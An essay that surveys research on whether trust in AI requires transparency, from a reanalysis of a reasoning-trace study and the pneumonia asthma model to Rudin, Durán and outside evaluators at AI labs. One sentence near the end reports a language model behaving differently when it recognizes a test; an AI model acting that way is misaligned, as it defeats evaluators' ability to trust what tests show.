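Palod and colleagues found that false trust was highest among people who saw only the answer. This contradicts their claim that reasoning traces and explanations produced afterward significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone. In a footnote, they attribute the result to participants who knew too little to tell right answers from wrong ones without an explanation, which would mean that the explanations helped those participants tell the difference.

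They also conclude that traces and one-sided explanations "are persuasive but not informative", because people accept more answers whether or not the answers are right. In the table, however, people accepted about 54 percent of wrong answers with or without the trace, while their acceptance of right answers rose from about 60 to 75 percent with it. The description fits the one-sided argument a little better, because acceptance of wrong answers rose by about 4 points, but acceptance of right answers still rose by about 14 points.

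This doesn't show that traces help. The paper's significance tests compare each of the other conditions with the one that gave arguments for and against, and never compare the trace with the answer alone. A rough calculation that treats all the judgments as independent gives p ≈ 0.14 for the difference in correct judgments between those two groups, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

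The case for showing both sides is also weaker than the paper suggests. People who saw both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, but the difference was significant only against the one-sided argument (p = 0.017), not against the answer alone (p = 0.156) or the trace (p = 0.139). They did make significantly more correct judgments than people who saw only the answer (p = 0.032). But in a simpler analysis in the same appendix, the estimated improvement ranges from −2.6 to 17.0 percentage points, which includes zero. People who saw the trace were just as accurate, so much the same case could be made for traces.

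At face value, the results show that the trace led people to accept more right answers, while arguments on both sides also led them to reject more wrong ones. Someone who would lose much more by accepting a wrong answer than by rejecting a right one should therefore prefer to see both sides.

This difference doesn't show up in the false-trust formula, which measures the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Out of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, people who saw only the answer would accept about 60 right ones and 54 wrong ones, so their false trust would be 54/114, or 47 percent. With the trace, they would accept 75 right ones and the same 54 wrong ones, so false trust would fall to 54/129, or 42 percent, even though they caught no more mistakes. It would be zero for someone who accepted one right answer and rejected everything else.

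Palod and colleagues also argue that people who saw both sides were well calibrated, because they accepted 57.3 percent of the answers when 50 percent were right. But people who saw only the answer accepted the same share and were worse at telling which answers were right. As with the user who accepted answers at random, the overall acceptance rate is weak evidence of whether people accept the right answers.

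When participants said they couldn't solve a problem, they did best with the trace, judging 58.9 percent of answers correctly, compared with 56.7 percent with both sides and 46.7 percent with the answer alone. When they said they already knew the solution, they did best with no explanation, at 80.0 percent. Some of these groups contain few judgments, so the differences are only suggestive.

Participants judged answers less accurately when they said the trace had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. In those cases, they accepted 86.7 percent of the answers and judged 55.8 percent correctly. When they said the trace hadn't helped, they accepted 35.6 percent and judged 66.7 percent correctly. Traces that seemed helpful may have persuaded them, but they rated each trace after judging the answer, so they may also have called a trace helpful because they already believed the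 answer.

The one-sided argument got the best ratings. Participants said in 83.0 percent of cases that it had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 56.5 percent for the trace. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written the argument from the problem and the finished answer, without any record of how R1 had reached that answer.

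## Can trust be justified without transparency?

Trust in an AI system can be justified without transparency if there is good evidence that it is reliable in the conditions where people will use it. People take medicines on this basis without knowing how they work. But some faults don't show up in tests, and people have found several by looking at how a model worked. The dispute is over how common such faults are and how much accuracy, privacy or money is worth giving up to catch them.

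### Errors that are hard to see from outside

Creel divides transparency into knowledge of a system's rules, its code and its individual runs, and gives two reasons for wanting it. Scientists often explain a phenomenon by identifying its parts and how they affect one another, which they can't do with a model whose parts they can't follow. They also need to find what Creel calls artifacts, results the designers neither expected nor wanted. Often the only way to check a computation is with another computation, so looking inside the system is one of the few ways to find an artifact.

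For example, researchers studied a neural network at Google that recognized objects in photos. To find out which features it associated with dumbbells, they started with an image of random noise and repeatedly kept whichever change the network rated as more like a dumbbell. The resulting pictures showed dumbbells with arms attached, perhaps because someone was holding the dumbbell in every training photo. Creel doubts that the engineers would have noticed this from the network's correct answers. Testing the network on photos of dumbbells lying on the floor might also have revealed the problem, but someone would have had to think of that test first.

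Another of Creel's cases favors the view that trust can be justified without transparency. Cosmologists found coding errors by testing two programs from outside and comparing them, although they then had to check details of the calculations before the programs agreed. Creel accepts that a system's record of success is important evidence, and objects only to giving up on transparency because a system is hard to understand.

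### How the asthma pattern came to light

The asthma pattern is the best-known fault of this kind. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues trace it to a mid-1990s project that tested whether machine learning could help decide whether to admit pneumonia patients to hospital or treat them at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of records, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

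The project also tried a program that produced if-then rules. It was less accurate, but people could read the rules, and one revealed the asthma pattern, which arose because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. The researchers were sure the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as removing asthma from the data, but rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. If pregnant women had also received especially aggressive treatment, for example, the networks might have rated them as safe to send home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could fix it by changing one weight.

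Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues built a model that was both accurate and readable. It adds up separate risk scores for 46 facts about the patient and for ten pairs of facts, and a doctor can view each score as a graph. On 4,352 patients not used in training, its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the better of two opaque methods. The graphs showed the asthma pattern again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, probably for the same reason. Doctors can delete or redraw such a graph.

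Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the fault. If 5 percent of asthmatic patients died with intensive care and 20 percent would have died without it, a model that predicted 5 percent would score better on those records than one that predicted 20 percent. But a doctor deciding whether to send an asthmatic patient home needs the 20 percent figure.

### Rudin's case for readable models

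Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that for decisions in medicine and criminal justice, people should use readable models instead of attaching explanations to black boxes. If a second model explains a black box correctly 90 percent of the time, users can't tell whether a given explanation is among the 10 percent that are wrong. If the explanations were always correct, users could replace the black box with the second model.

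Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are less accurate, the usual objection to them, at least for data made up of meaningful facts such as age or number of arrests. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York City's power grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1 percent on a fixed set of data. Reading the models helped the team find mistakes in the data and false assumptions about where it came from, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

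Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 facts, and its formula is a trade secret. From records in Broward County, Florida, a program called CORELS produced a much shorter model. It predicts an arrest within two years for

- men aged 18 to 20,
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and
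- anyone with more than three prior offenses.

The shorter tool predicts an arrest for people who meet its criteria and no arrest for everyone else. On the Broward County data, it made each kind of mistake about as often as COMPAS did. This is strong evidence that COMPAS gains little from its length, but it comes from one county, and both tools may be too inaccurate to help decide who stays in prison.

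Clerical errors are also less likely with a short model. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73 percent chance of at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), while a form with three entries has a 3 percent chance. A judge who can read the model can also see which factors it omits. COMPAS doesn't include the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

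Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. A milder rule would require companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are. The ban would not reduce accuracy, but it would leave many systems untouched. Rudin has never come across a high-stakes problem that needed a black box, but most of that experience is with tabular data, and nobody has a short list of rules that can do what a large language model does.

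### Computational reliabilism

Reliabilism is the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Someone with good eyesight can be justified in believing that a bus is coming without knowing how eyes work. In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) applies this idea to algorithms and calls the result computational reliabilism. On this view, a person is justified in believing a system's output if and only if a reliable system produced it. A system is reliable if its outputs are true, or scientifically valid, most of the time. It must also tend to be right across an appropriate range of cases, so a good record alone isn't enough.

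People judge whether a system meets this standard from what Durán calls reliability indicators, which come in three types.

- Technical performance covers accuracy, error rates, checks against independent data and the past success of the methods used. Therac-25, a radiation machine whose software faults led to overdoses, did badly here. Its makers had tested it poorly and included no backup safety mechanism.
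- Scientific practice covers how far the system draws on established theories, concepts and expertise.
- Social construction of reliability covers what happens when other researchers debate the results, try to replicate them and compare them with what they already know.

BenevolentAI illustrates the social indicators. The program searched biomedical data and papers and proposed baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for Covid-19. Other scientists warned that the drug could harm patients with weak immune systems. The team behind the proposal accepted limits on when to rely on the program, and later laboratory tests supported the proposal.

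Durán's example of an unreliable system is a neural network that Wu and Zhang built in 2016 to recognize criminals by their faces. They used more than 1,850 ID photos, about 1,120 of people with no convictions and the rest of people who had been convicted of crimes or were wanted for them. The network sorted the faces by features such as the distance between the eyes and the curve of the mouth, with an AUC of 0.954. Durán reads this as about 95 percent of faces classified correctly, but AUC measures how well a model ranks cases, not how many it gets right. Wu and Zhang also retrained the network with the "criminal" and "non-criminal" labels assigned at random. Its accuracy fell to 48 percent, which they took as evidence that the original result did not come from overfitting, in which a model fits accidents of its training data.

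According to Durán, someone could see exactly how a network got from a face to the label "criminal" and still have no justification for believing that the person is a criminal. Under computational reliabilism, the network is not trustworthy despite its high score, because it lacks the scientific indicators of reliability. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and the network has no connection to criminology, psychology or law.

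Durán is surely right about the network, but the example is weaker evidence against transparency than it seems. A judge who learned that the network looked only at facial features would have an excellent reason to ignore it, and Durán concedes in a footnote that a defender of explanations could say something similar. Finding out whether a system draws on criminology also requires some transparency about its design, because someone has to know what went into it. Durán leaves open how to weigh conflicting indicators, which matters for any system that is very accurate but has no theory behind it.

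### Drugs, doctors and double standards

The most persuasive examples of justified trust without understanding come from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies people's moods. Relying on theory has sometimes done harm. Surgeons used to remove far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because they reasoned that this would stop the cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was wrong. By the same logic, a hospital should judge a diagnostic program as it would a drug, by whether it works in careful trials.

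Some writers conclude that preferring an interpretable program to a more accurate one may be a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems, and that designers have reason to consider this. An accurate program doesn't help patients if doctors ignore it, and Creel cites research in which a lack of explanations kept doctors from using tools that reduced errors. This is a good practical reason to build interpretable systems, but it doesn't show that the doctors were right to distrust tools that lacked explanations.

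A better reply is that a tablet has the same chemistry in every hospital, while a program that reads X-rays may be used with new equipment, and its maker may update it after the trial.

Doctors' decisions can be as hard to understand as any program's. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) worry that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent people are. Three experiments by Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) suggest that people demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. Their explanation, as Emma Young (2022) reports for the British Psychological Society, is that people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

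In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill restates the argument of Zerilli and colleagues as two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as people, and the second is that, if so, asking for more transparency from AI is a mistake. Hill rejects the argument. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh also defend a higher standard for algorithms in two kinds of situations.

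Even if people are as opaque as neural networks, the second premise is doubtful. Patients have no alternative to opaque doctors, but engineers can often choose to build a more transparent model. A model's mistakes can also affect more people. A doctor who underestimates the risk from asthma endangers their own patients, and a colleague may notice, while a model with the same fault could endanger patients in every hospital that installed it.

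### Explanation as a search

Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, argue that people will always have to take some of what AI systems tell them on trust. They treat explanation as a search in which the explainer has to find an idea the listener already knows and connect the new one to it. For example, an engineer could help a doctor understand a program that combines many decision trees by comparing it to getting second opinions, but the engineer may not think of that comparison before their meeting ends.

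In their mathematical model, the explainer knows N concepts and the listener shares K of them. The model makes these assumptions:

- Both sides are honest, want the explanation to succeed and communicate perfectly.
- The explainer can put everything they know into words.
- Every concept the explainer knows is linked to every other, so the explainer can try any of them next.
- The listener accepts any chain of links, however long.
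- The explainer tries one concept at a time, without knowing which ones the listener shares, and every attempt has a cost.

The average number of attempts needed is

N / (K + 1)

If an explainer has 300 concepts and the listener shares 9 of them, an explanation takes 30 attempts on average. If the listener shares 29, it takes 10. An explainer with more concepts needs more attempts if the number of shared concepts stays the same, so Truong and colleagues expect more expert AI systems to be harder to learn from.

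They also show that it can be rational for two sides to give up before trying a concept that would have worked, because they can't know that it would. Suppose both sides initially think that any amount of overlap is equally likely. The first attempt then has a 1 in 2 chance of success. Each failure suggests less overlap, so the chance falls to 1 in 3, then 1 in 4, and so on. If a successful explanation is worth ten times the effort of an attempt, the two sides should stop after nine failures, when the chance is 1 in 11.

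Most of these assumptions make explaining easier than it is in real life, which strengthens the conclusion that it can fail. The blind search makes explaining harder, though. A good teacher asks what a student already knows, and a chatbot can do the same. The model therefore doesn't show how often explanation fails. It also doesn't show that trust is justified when explanation fails, since the listener could reject the advice instead, as Truong and colleagues acknowledge. They recommend that AI systems earn trust through independent checks and a record of good results in a particular field, as calculators did.

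### When transparency has a price

Lipton warned that insisting on transparent models could harm patients if opaque ones predict better. Researchers on the pneumonia project of the 1990s took that risk when they chose a readable model over neural networks. The networks had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for the readable model, so out of 100 pairs of patients in which one died and the other survived, they would have ranked about nine more pairs correctly. Some of that advantage may have been worthless, however, because models could score better on the test by learning patterns like the one for asthma. Without knowing which patterns produced the advantage, a hospital can't tell how much useful accuracy it gives up by choosing the readable model.

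Explanations can also serve the wrong people. Weller (2017), in *Challenges for Transparency*, lists eight purposes of transparency. Six broadly benefit society if the explanations are faithful, such as helping a developer fix a system or someone challenge a court's decision. The other two benefit the company that deploys the system: keeping users comfortable so that they continue to use the product, and steering them toward an action, as when Amazon explains a recommendation in the hope of a sale. Even a faithful explanation can be manipulative if the company chose it from many others because it suited the company best.

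Weller uses a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues to show how little an explanation may need to contain. Researchers tried to cut in line at a library copying machine. When they just asked, 60 percent of people let them. When they added "because I have to make copies", which added no information, 93 percent did. When they gave a real reason, that they were in a rush, 94 percent did. The researchers wanted only a few copies, so people had little reason to think hard about the request. People might be more careful when the explanation concerns a loan or a diagnosis.

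Publishing everything about a system can expose private data, discourage companies from developing new ones, and help people game the system. Rudin responds to the last concern by arguing that a system people can game is probably badly designed. Improving your credit score, for example, should require becoming a better borrower. This argument holds when a system directly measures what it is meant to assess, but many systems rely on indirect signs. If a bank flags transfers just under a certain amount as possible fraud, thieves who learn the amount will transfer a different amount.

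Weller also gives an example in which accurate information makes everyone worse off. Six drivers travel between two towns, and each can take one of two routes. Each route has a narrow stretch that takes 10 minutes times the number of cars on it, and a wide stretch that takes 50 minutes plus 1 minute per car. With three cars on each route, every trip takes 30 + 53 = 83 minutes. The drivers then learn of a shortcut that connects the two narrow stretches and takes 10 minutes plus 1 minute per car. The first driver to use it needs only 30 + 11 + 40 = 81 minutes, so others follow. They stop switching when two cars are using the shortcut and two are on each of the old routes, at which point every trip takes 92 minutes. The example refutes the general claim that more disclosure can only help, but it doesn't show that transparent models are harmful, because the information is about roads and not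 about how a model works.

### Whether the tests match the use

The two sides disagree less about the pneumonia model than one might expect. Durán considers its predictions statistically accurate and attributes doctors' distrust to different assumptions about what the model should predict. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls it a good model for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. The model's test score was the same for both uses, although it was reliable for insurance and dangerous for treatment decisions.

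Justifying trust without transparency therefore depends mainly on whether reliability tests cover the situations in which people will use the system. Durán's own definition requires a system to be right across an appropriate range of cases. Durán accepts that a system may be reliable in only one place, and gives the example of Watson for Oncology, IBM's program for recommending cancer treatments. It reportedly did well in the United States, although journalists found that IBM had exaggerated many of its claims. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of Watson's outputs matched or came close to local doctors' best judgment.

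Rudin describes a neural network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" printed on some images. Hospitals often use portable X-ray machines for patients who are too ill to move, so the word probably helped the network guess who was sick. Such a network could become much less accurate in a hospital with different equipment, and tests at the original hospital would not reveal this weakness.

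*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) acknowledges a similar gap when people and AI work together. The paper treats a record of a person and an AI doing better together than either did alone as evidence of reliability. But researchers can calculate this advantage only once they know the right answers, and it doesn't indicate whether the advantage will last if the data or the people change. A language model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

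A hospital could have discovered the model's error about asthma without transparency, by letting the model decide which patients to send home and counting the deaths. Reading the model revealed the error before anyone died. But a model still needs testing, because readers catch only what looks wrong to them, and doctors might have accepted an equally false rule that sounded plausible.

When tests and experience cover the conditions of use, also demanding transparency can lead to avoidable deaths. Weller suggests that society may come to accept self-driving cars as it accepts aircraft autopilots, if the cars pass safety tests and accidents are extremely rare. Refusing them until someone fully understands how they work would mean more deaths from ordinary driving in the meantime. The case for transparency is much stronger when nobody can list beforehand how the conditions of use will differ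 from the tests and the first failure could be a disaster.

### Trusting the inspectors

Most users will never inspect a model, but they can rely on someone who has. Rozario and Čevora (2023), in *Explainable AI does not provide the explanations end-users are asking for*, think users gain more from rigorous testing than from explanations. They value disclosure mainly because outsiders need access to such things as the training data to test a model independently. A user can then justifiably trust a system that is opaque to them if the inspectors are competent and free to report what they find.

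The largest AI companies have begun to give outside inspectors access. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), six METR staff members have much the same access to the company as its employees. Anthropic compares them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with the research organizations METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

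These arrangements give outsiders a much better basis for judging the models than a company's own assurances. But the comparison with banks is generous, because bank examiners work for public authorities that can order a bank to change its practices, while METR is a nonprofit whose main power is to publish. *Seeing without knowing*, an article on the limits of transparency, warns against assuming that people who can see a system can also understand and govern it. Inspectors with full access to a large neural network still can't follow most of what it does, so they too rely heavily on tests.

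Users also need a way to judge the inspectors, and Durán's indicators would work here too. An evaluator deserves more trust if it has found real faults before, if other evaluators reach the same conclusions, and if it has published findings that embarrassed the company. Redactions and delays in its reports make it harder to judge. A reader can't tell whether a missing passage would have changed the conclusion, and a report that arrives months late may describe a model that millions of people have already been using.
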